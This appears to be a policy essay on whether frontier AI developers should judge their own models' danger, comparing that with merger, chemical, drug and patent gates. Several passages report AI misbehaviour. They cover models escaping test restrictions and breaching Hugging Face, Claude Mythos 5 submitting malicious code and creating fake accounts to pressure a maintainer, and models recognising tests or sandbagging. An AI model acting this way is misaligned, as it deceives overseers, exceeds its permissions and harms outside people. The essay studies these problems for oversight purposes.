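OpenAI's judgement about Astra has had a more direct test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". A cyber range is a simulated company network for practising attacks. Zero Energy was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The Institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

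The test conditions favored the models in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Real companies have defenders, though many have weaker networks than this one. The finding still suggests that OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty in August.

The Institute's test is weaker evidence about self-assessment in general, because OpenAI had already rated its model as dangerous. That rating brought extra safeguards and unwelcome attention, so the company had little reason to exaggerate. The greater concern is that a developer will wrongly rate a model as safe. To detect that error, the Institute would have to test models that their developers had placed below the threshold.

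The rating also came too late to guard against harm during testing, as would any gate applied at the point of sale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several such incidents have involved models escaping their restrictions during testing.

### Models that recognise tests

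In other industries, the firm knows its product better than the regulator does. A frontier AI developer may be unsure about its own model, because the model can affect its test results. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would in use, so that the developer underestimates how often it deceives people or breaks rules. It can also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so that the developer underestimates what it can do. Sandbagging is the greater danger for capability thresholds, because tests of hacking or weapons knowledge measure ability. A good score shows that the model can do the task, but a bad score may mean that it can't, that the testers failed to draw out the ability, or that the model held back.

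By 2025, models had some ability to tell tests from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues, tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later models have improved. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

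In July 2026, during one of the Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The Institute reported no harm. It later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models for "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", published in October. The newer models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they are safer or better at spotting a test.

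Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, make tests more realistic, or study the model's internal workings. The first method is becoming less useful. The Institute reports in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", also from December 2026, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An honest notice therefore gives a regulator less assurance than it would in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, where FDA toxicologists could assume that the rats in an animal study did not know what result the sponsor wanted.

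### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

AI developers can change their own thresholds, whereas merging companies can't raise the reporting threshold and chemical companies can't redefine unreasonable risk. Developers have often changed theirs. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

Anthropic has substantially changed its threshold for automated research. In March 2025 it set one level at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it said this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new threshold required models to be able to stand in for its entire research staff or double the rate of progress. It revised the definition in April and again on 8 July. Its August report assessed its models as of a week after the July revision.

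The July revision dealt with a case in which other sources of progress are shrinking. If computing power grew more slowly, progress without AI tools might fall to half its usual rate, and AI tools might bring it back up. AI would then have doubled progress compared with what it would have been, but the overall rate would not have changed, so the threshold would not be crossed under the revised text.

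This definition fits the company's aim of detecting the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing. Anthropic also explained the change in a public log and declared the threshold met four months later under the same text, so the change is hard to see as an attempt to avoid the threshold. The move away from entry-level work in February was more convenient, because it raised the threshold just as the company was finding it harder to show with confidence that it was below the old one. However, the new policy also requires the company to publish regular risk reports whether or not it has crossed a threshold.

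The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also changed what a threshold commits the company to. An earlier version allowed release only if a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This argument has some merit, but it would apply to almost any costly safeguard.

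Companies sometimes rewrite their own rules after breaking them. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its new policy extended the testing interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and the evidence on drug reviews gives this some support. But Anthropic was also able to respond to a missed deadline by giving itself a longer one, which the FDA would have had to ask Congress for.

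Axios reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that its models are approaching the top thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the previous version's sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance and so were not much of a commitment. It also raised concerns about the cyber thresholds, which later mattered in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's.

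Developers need to revise some of their thresholds because the early policies described models that nobody had seen. A threshold fixed by statute in 2023 would probably have been wrong by 2026, as the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon be. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see the change, but the law gives nobody the power to refuse it.

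### Leaving the judgement with developers, or taking it away

The first argument for self-assessment is that developers have the models, the computing power and the people who know how to test them. Even METR, which had unusual access, needed eleven weeks to estimate one quantity at one company, and its estimate still had a wide interval.

Self-classification also has the advantage of speed. OpenAI needed a few days of testing to decide that it could not rule out Critical capability. A 90-day review like the EPA's would last longer than the six weeks between some of this year's releases, and the EPA usually missed its deadline once it had to decide every case. Delay could also reduce safety if defenders need a new model to find software flaws before attackers do.

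Developers also have reputations to protect. Anthropic has admitted to late tests, an unnoticed filter gap and subjective judgements, which is more candid than most of what companies in other industries file. But concern for reputation has the most influence on companies that want customers, staff and regulators to trust them on safety, and less on a developer that competes by being less restrictive. Candid developers are also at a disadvantage if their rivals say nothing and attract less criticism.

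A developer benefits if it finds that its model is below a capability threshold, and its staff know this when they judge doubtful cases. Anthropic accepts part of the argument against relying on developers' own assessments. Its policy says that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

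Proposals for prior approval go back to 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested an independent body to license the most advanced models. "An FDA for AI?" (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines the idea. It defines approval regulation as licensing that depends on a required minimum of experiments. On this view, the FDA's power comes as much from the trials that companies must run as from its final decision. Carpenter has also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before FDA deadlines.

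Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers retrain a model, connect it to new tools and release variants, so it is hard to say what an agency would have approved. Drug trials measure known outcomes in a known group of patients, while the possible harms from AI are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. Risks can also spread beyond the product's users. And several companies may share the work of building, adapting and running a model, leaving no single applicant responsible for all of it.

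They leave open the possibility of approval. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests, and suggest that this will reduce some of the difficulties. Their account of the obstacles is persuasive, but two of them, products that keep changing and the lack of measurements, also weaken self-assessment. If nobody knows what a test score implies about real harm, neither does the developer. An agency that required tests before release would at least give companies a reason to improve them, just as drug companies had to develop better tests after 1962.

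A notify-and-wait rule would fall between the two, and Anthropic has begun a private version of the wait. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The wait is an experiment. It applies to internal use, which carries the risk of AI speeding up its own development and which rules about sale do not affect.

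The fourteen-day wait gives Anthropic's staff time to test a model before it starts helping to build the next one. No law gives outsiders a right to object during the wait, and Anthropic can shorten or drop it, just as it can change any of its thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute or METR could use the time if Anthropic gave them the model on the first day, though METR took more than five times as long to estimate the speed-up.

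## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each row of the table describes one gate, from what the firm files to what officials can still do years later.

| Regime | Notice | Required evidence | Clock | If officials do nothing | Later power to act | Share closely examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act exemption | Database entry | Own assessment, kept on file | None | Sale can start at once | Re-evaluate, order correction, fine | None yet; rules apply from December 2027 | Entry no longer gives the provider's grounds |
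| US mergers above the threshold | Required | Deal data, existing documents | 30 days | Companies may merge | Sue at any time | 2.1% in 2025 | Deals more than doubled in 2021, close reviews rose 38% |
| US mergers below the threshold | None | None | None | Companies may merge | Sue at any time | Under 1% | Exemption made action on dialysis deals about 90% less likely |
| New US chemicals to 2016 | Required | Only tests already done | 90 days | Production may start | Very weak | About 20% | Some action on 11% of chemicals |
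| New US chemicals since 2016 | Required | As before, but officials can insist on tests | 90 days | Company keeps waiting | Enforce its order | All need a finding | Deadline usually met under 10% of the time |
| Self-declared food ingredients | Optional | Company's own safety case | None | Sale continues | Declare it an unapproved additive | None of the unreported ones | 1,000 to 3,000 went unreported |
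| Food packaging | Required | Identity, use, safety data | 120 days | Sale allowed | End the notice's effect | No figure | FDA ended 35 PFAS notices in 2025 |
| Drug trials | Required | Trial plan, animal tests, manufacturing | 30 days | Trial may start | Stop the trial | All | About 9% put on hold |
| Futures and event contracts | Required | Short explanation | One business day | Trading starts | Narrow grounds, or a 90-day review | Three event-contract reviews since 2011 | Sports contracts kept trading |
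| French permits | Full application | What each procedure lists | Usually two months | Permit granted | Withdraw within four months if unlawful | No figure | Effect on speed and quality unmeasured |
| Frontier AI models | Reports, mostly at or after release | Company's own risk assessment | None | Release goes ahead | Fines; EU can order withdrawal | Few, with the company's consent | Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in three months |

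The EPA looked closely at 20 per cent of cases and the merger agencies at 2 per cent, but these shares are hard to compare because the reviews differed in depth. A second request can occupy a merging company for months, while the EPA's full review of a chemical often rested on comparisons with similar molecules.

Most rows also differ in several columns at once, but two comparisons come closer to isolating a cause. The EPA had 90 days for its review both before and after 2016, but only since then has it had to make a decision. American mergers face the same law whether or not the companies have to report them.

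### What fifty close reviews can catch

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 notices a year, each from a firm that says the strict rules do not cover its product. The firm is wrong in 100 of them. Staff can examine 50 notices closely and spot 80 per cent of the errors in those.

If they choose the 50 at random, about five will be wrong and they will catch four. A firm with a wrong notice therefore has a 4 per cent chance of being caught. If complying with the strict rules would cost more than the firm's expected fine, misclassifying saves money on average, so the fine has to be at least 25 times the cost of complying to remove the incentive.

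If the notices contain enough detail for staff to pick out the doubtful ones, and half of the 50 they examine are wrong, staff catch 20. The risk of being caught rises to 20 per cent, and the fine need only exceed five times the saving. To catch 20 by choosing at random, they would have to examine 250 notices, which would take five times the staff.

The assumption that half are wrong is plausible. American merger agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025 and took action against 16 reported deals, though some of those actions will have followed requests from the year before. The assumption that a tenth of all notices are wrong is close to the 9 per cent of drug trials that the FDA puts on hold.

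If notices and errors both double while the staff stays the same, officials catch 20 of 200 errors and the factor rises to ten. The table adds two calculations. One assumes that a tenth of the errors officials miss are discovered later and draw the same fine. The other gives the largest saving that a €15 million fine can deter if no missed errors are discovered later. The AI Act sets €15 million as the maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk rules by a mid-sized provider, one with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million.

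| Notices and errors | How staff choose | Errors caught | Fine needed, as a multiple of the saving | With later discovery | Saving a €15 million fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100 | At random | 4 | 25 | 7.4 | €600,000 |
| 1,000 and 100 | Half are wrong | 20 | 5 | 3.6 | €3 million |
| 2,000 and 200 | At random | 4 | 50 | 8.5 | €300,000 |
| 2,000 and 200 | Half are wrong | 20 | 10 | 5.3 | €1.5 million |

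These figures assume that the fine is all a firm stands to lose. If a firm must also start complying once officials catch it, the multiples 25, 5 and 10 become 24, 4 and 9. Damage to its reputation would lower them further. The figures also assume that officials never object to a correct notice, and that every firm that misclassifies its system files a notice and knows the classification is wrong. In practice, a firm that files no notice runs almost no risk from this kind of review, and fines do not deter a firm that has made an honest mistake.

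The assumption that every detected error leads to a fine matters most for Europe, where an authority has to show that a provider misclassified its system to get around the rules. If it could show this in only one of every four detected cases, the fine would have to be 20 times the saving instead of five times, or 100 times if staff chose what to check at random. At 100 times, a €15 million fine would deter misclassification only when it saved less than €150,000.

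Later discovery helps most where review is weakest. It cuts the multiple from 25 to about 7 when staff choose what to review at random, but only from 5 to 3.6 when they choose well. It only works if the regulator can still act after the review deadline, which the EPA could hardly do before 2016. The harm has also usually happened by the time of discovery.

Making refusal the default has a larger effect. Suppose staff choose well and every wrongly classified product is harmful. Under tacit approval, 80 harmful products reach the market and no harmless one waits. If silence means refusal, officials clear 25 harmless products and, by mistake, five harmful ones. The other 950 wait, so the change keeps 75 more harmful products off the market but holds up 875 harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong clearance does at least about 12 times as much damage as a wrong hold, or nine times if staff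 choose at random.

That comparison understates two effects of refusal. Firms would have less to gain from a false claim, so fewer would make one. But unread notices would accumulate, by 950 a year at an office that receives 1,000 and clears 50. Staff would also do better to read the easy cases first, as the EPA has been doing with its exemptions.

In practice a regulator doesn't know that 100 of its notices are wrong. It can only estimate the number by reviewing a random sample, because notices that staff picked for looking doubtful are a poor guide to the rest. In fifty random reviews it would normally find between one and eight errors, which is consistent with an error rate of 2.5 per cent or 20 per cent. It would need several years of such reviews to get a usable figure.

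Few agencies seem to try to monitor the decisions companies make privately. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) recommended that the FDA monitor companies' decisions about food ingredients through random audits "or some other means". In 2017 the FDA published guidance on how companies should document those decisions, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO's recommendation that companies be required to give the FDA basic information about each decision is still open.

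### Patent examiners and the pull of the default

The default could explain the results in the table, since it determines the outcome of every case that officials don't reach. Frakes and Wasserman's study of hurried patent examiners supports this.

A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. To refuse an invention as obvious, she usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why an engineer would have combined them. Granting is the legal default and takes almost no written justification. Frakes and Wasserman therefore predicted that hurried examiners would err towards granting.

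The first promotion that cut the time examiners had for each application raised their grant rate by 3.8 percentage points, and the rate rose further with each later promotion. After these promotions, a smaller share of the inventions that examiners approved also won patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that applicants were no more likely to appeal refusals by hurried examiners, which suggests that the extra mistakes were mostly wrong grants.

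The US Army Corps of Engineers shows the opposite pattern. A builder who needs an ordinary permit must wait for the Corps to decide, and in Wright's study busy offices delayed solar projects but didn't stop them. Lack of time led to wrong clearances at the Patent Office and delays at the Corps, as one would expect from their defaults. The EPA's record also fits. Before 2016, chemicals went on sale without being assessed, and since then unassessed chemicals have waited in a queue.

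Delay also causes harm. Of the 19 chemical manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 described delays in the EPA's reviews. They said the delays strained relations with customers and gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check every account.

But the default predicts only which kind of error a regulator will make, not how many. The FDA's drug-trial rule has the same default as the old chemicals rule, yet FDA reviewers read every filing and stop one in eleven. In European merger control a missed deadline also means approval, but the Commission almost never misses one. Regulators also make wrong approvals when the default is to wait. Carpenter and his colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines, although a missed deadline would have kept those drugs off the market.

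### What officials can read in the notice

The content of the notice explains more. Wollmann concludes from the dialysis industry that the "binding constraint on antitrust enforcement is timely information". He cites Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the merger law, who complained in 1975 that officials learned of deals from the newspapers and could miss any deal the *Wall Street Journal* missed. The likelihood of enforcement differs by about 90 per cent between deals with a notice and deals without one, which is the largest effect anyone has measured in these cases.

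A merger notice works well because it gives officials most of what they need to see the danger. If it lists the clinics a chain owns and those it is buying, an official with patient numbers can work out the rise in concentration in a few minutes. Drug trial notices contain evidence that a toxicologist can judge, and missing evidence is a reason to stop the trial. Chemical notices before 2016 usually lacked test data, and many food ingredients went on sale without any notice. The gates tended to perform better where officials could learn more in time to act, though this is a judgement based on a few very different industries.

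Sports contracts do not fit this pattern, because the CFTC had the information it needed and let them trade. Trans fat does not fit either, because food companies did not hide it. A regulator also learns little from a notice if the company has altered the documents, as the Justice Department alleged KKR did.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) gives a theoretical account of why it matters who controls the evidence. In its model, a product is either good or bad, and the firm gains the same amount from approval either way. The firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

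Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 9 from approving a bad one. It will then approve whenever it is at least 90 per cent sure the product is good, because at 90 per cent the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). Suppose also that both sides start out 80 per cent sure, and that tests are free and instant.

If the firm decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application, it stops as soon as confidence that the product is good reaches 90 per cent. All the good products eventually reach that level, and some bad ones reach it through lucky results. Of 100 products, the regulator approves all 80 good ones and about nine of the 20 bad ones, since one approved product in ten is bad. If the regulator can commit in advance to a standard of proof, it can insist on near certainty, and if tests are free it makes no errors.

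Henry and Ottaviani show that this ranking largely reverses once tests cost money or delay matters. The firm pays for the tests, so a higher bar makes it abandon more good products after a run of poor results. The regulator doesn't pay for the tests or count the firm's profit, so it sets the bar too high. Letting the firm decide when to apply can then be better for society, even though more bad products get through.

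They also find that a regulator does better to fix its standard before testing starts than to ask for more evidence whenever it isn't satisfied. The best fixed standard is lower than the one the regulator would apply if it could keep asking, and both sides gain because the firm tests for longer. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for more evidence, but this result implies that the same power also has a drawback when the product is good.

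A tacit-approval gate in which officials can't pause the review deadline resembles the version of the model where the firm is in control, except that in the model the regulator reads every application. The firm tests until confidence reaches 90 per cent only because the regulator would refuse at 89. If the file is likely to go unread, the firm has little reason to test at all. The model therefore supports trusting the firm only if there is scrutiny that a short-staffed regulator can't provide. It also assumes that the firm can't hide bad results, which is hard to guarantee outside a supervised drug trial.

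### When more staff would help

More reviewers would have helped in some of these cases, such as the merger surge of 2021 and the EPA's backlog. For patents, Jotwell reports an estimate that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year, covered by applicants' fees, and save over $900 million in legal and application costs.

But a small staff can do a lot when firms expect a serious review. The FTC's notification office ran on a few million dollars a year. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026), the department took ten of that year's 18 merger actions. Six of the ten needed no lawsuit, because companies dropped two of the deals and restructured four after officials raised concerns. In the calculation above, better notices helped as much as having five times the staff.

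A regulator can see a problem and choose not to act, which the default, the notice and the number of staff don't explain. The CFTC did this with sports contracts, and the EPA's strictness towards new chemicals varied widely from year to year under the same law. If officials object to only half of the 20 errors they catch, the fine has to exceed ten times the saving instead of five. Such a change of policy can weaken deterrence as much as doubling the workload.

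### What a filing could show about an AI model

A developer that judges its model to be below a capability threshold is like a firm that files one of the 1,000 notices, except that there are far fewer developers. METR found safety policies at 12 companies. If each filed notices for four models a year, the regulator would receive 48, and a staff that could examine 50 would examine them all.

The risk of detection would then depend only on whether reviewers recognised errors. If they spotted 80 per cent of them, a fine slightly larger than the saving would be enough, but if they spotted only 10 per cent, it would have to be ten times the saving. For frontier AI, the ability to tell a dangerous model from a safe one is scarce, and hiring more people to read filings would not supply it.

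Market shares show the danger of a merger almost directly, but nothing in an AI developer's filing does the same for an AI system. The nearest equivalent is the computing power used in training, which officials can check and a company finds hard to disguise. Like the size of a deal, however, it is easy to read off the form but only loosely related to harm. Both measures also become less useful over time. The National Law Review reports that deals worth $1 billion or more rose from about 13 per cent of reported mergers in fiscal 2019 to about 32 per cent in 2025, so a billion-dollar price is now a much less selective test. Computing thresholds are also becoming less useful as algorithms improve.

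A filing could contain test scores, but reviewers would have the same doubts as the company about what the scores mean. They would learn more from a description of how the company tested the model, including how long it spent, which tools it gave the model and which results it found surprising. The drug-trial rule suggests that the reviewers' most useful power would be to object because a company left a question unanswered.

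### Taking a model back

When a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access, it can add safeguards or switch the model off. A regulator that can order these steps is better placed than the FTC was with Instagram, because withdrawing a model does not require years of litigation over how to separate two businesses. Withdrawal would still disrupt customers who had built products on the model, and it would not undo an attack already carried out.

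Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. An order to withdraw the model can then take it off the developer's website but not delete the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards. No other gate in the table has such a weak remedy. The FDA, for example, could stop further sales of the coated pizza boxes. Once weights are public, a regulator can in effect only fine the developer, so nearly all the protection has to come before release.

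Internal use raises a different problem, because a developer may run a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. A notice at the point of sale comes too late to prevent harm from that earlier use. California requires companies to give officials summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use, but officials get no chance to object before that use begins.

The default also serves a different purpose when reviewers can read every filing. With 1,000 notices, it determines the outcome for those nobody has read, but with 48 it determines the outcome for those reviewers have read and still can't judge when time runs out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated that kind of doubt as crossing a threshold, whereas a tacit approval rule would treat it as not crossing one.

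### Thirty days or ninety

Some frontier releases have been only six weeks apart, so a company could have two newer models ready before a 90-day review period for the first one ended. A 30-day period would fit between releases, but METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

The FDA can review a drug trial in 30 days because the sponsor submits animal studies in a familiar form and has often met officials beforehand. There is no agreed set of tests for AI systems yet. If there were, a month might be enough for a regulator to check that a developer had run them properly, though not to repeat them.

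Regulators could get more time in two ways. They could start the review period when a company begins using a model internally, so that part of it passes while the company prepares for release. Or they could require a full review only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one they examined. The second option would spare minor updates, but it would still rely on self-classification, because the developer would have to judge whether an update was minor.

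### Paying for reviewers, and borrowing them

Merger filing fees brought in $564 million in fiscal 2025, or about $280,000 for each reported deal. The same fee on 48 AI filings would raise about $13.5 million. That would fund a modest office, which would have to recruit from the same pool of specialists as the companies it reviews. A dozen developers could easily afford higher fees, but an agency funded by so few companies would lose a significant share of its revenue if any one of them stopped paying. Fees based on turnover or computing power would be steadier than fees per filing. Drug companies' fees came with review deadlines for the FDA, and the safety record of drugs approved just before those deadlines is a reason not to tie fees to deadlines.

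The White House's SI Force has instead told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This adds reviewers quickly and costs taxpayers little. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will resemble the panels that judge food ingredients for the companies that make them. The auditors' independence would depend largely on whether a developer could dismiss an auditor who found against it, and whether auditors reported directly to officials. Alternatively, an agency could appoint the auditors and pay them from a common fund that developers contributed to.

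METR and the UK AI Security Institute could do the triage that makes a small staff effective. To do this, they would need access that doesn't depend on a developer's consent, including access to a few models chosen at random from those that developers rated safe. Outsiders also need to know what the evaluators test. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

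Congress is considering three bills that would create a stronger gate. Hashim and colleagues report that the bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would put AI in the same row of the table as new chemicals since 2016. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

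These bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a separate Senate draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block models. The California, New York and Illinois laws compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They give officials more information but set no deadline for them to act on it.

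### Why the comparison may be too gloomy

The worst results in the table came from cases that officials didn't know about. Nobody at the FTC knew that a chain had bought the other dialysis clinic in town, and nobody at the FDA knew about tara flour. By contrast, every AI regulator knows who the leading developers are. Their releases make the news, and rivals, academics and hobbyists start probing a new model within hours. A company that released a dangerous model under a safe rating could expect someone to notice, so the chance of later discovery is well above the one in ten used in the arithmetic.

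Errors may also last less time with AI models than with mergers. A merger is more or less permanent, whereas a developer will assess another model within weeks and can correct the mistake then. Developers have some reason to assess their models accurately, since a model that can sabotage research or break out of its test environment endangers them first.

These are good reasons to expect fewer hidden errors in the models companies sell. They apply less to models that companies keep for themselves, which outsiders can't probe. They also depend on there being few developers. As training costs fall, smaller companies with less money for testing and less reputation to lose will reach the same capabilities, and the regulator's position will be more like the FTC's.

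### Why it may be too hopeful

Counting errors equally and adding them up is reasonable for clinics or hiring tools, where 80 missed errors do roughly 80 times the harm of one. But a single wrongly cleared model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than all the other errors combined. No fine would properly deter that error either, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

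Deterrence also works only if a firm knows when it is breaking the rule. The owner of two clinics in a small town knows that it has a monopoly, but an AI developer may wrongly believe that its model is below a threshold because the model detected the test and changed its behaviour.

Errors in the AI filings may not be independent. When one chain misjudges a merger, that is no evidence that the next chain's filing is wrong, so mistakes are spread across the 1,000 notices. AI developers, by contrast, use many of the same public benchmarks, hire from the same small group of testers and train their models in similar ways. If a standard test for hacking ability has a blind spot, all 48 filings could contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who relied on that test would clear them all.
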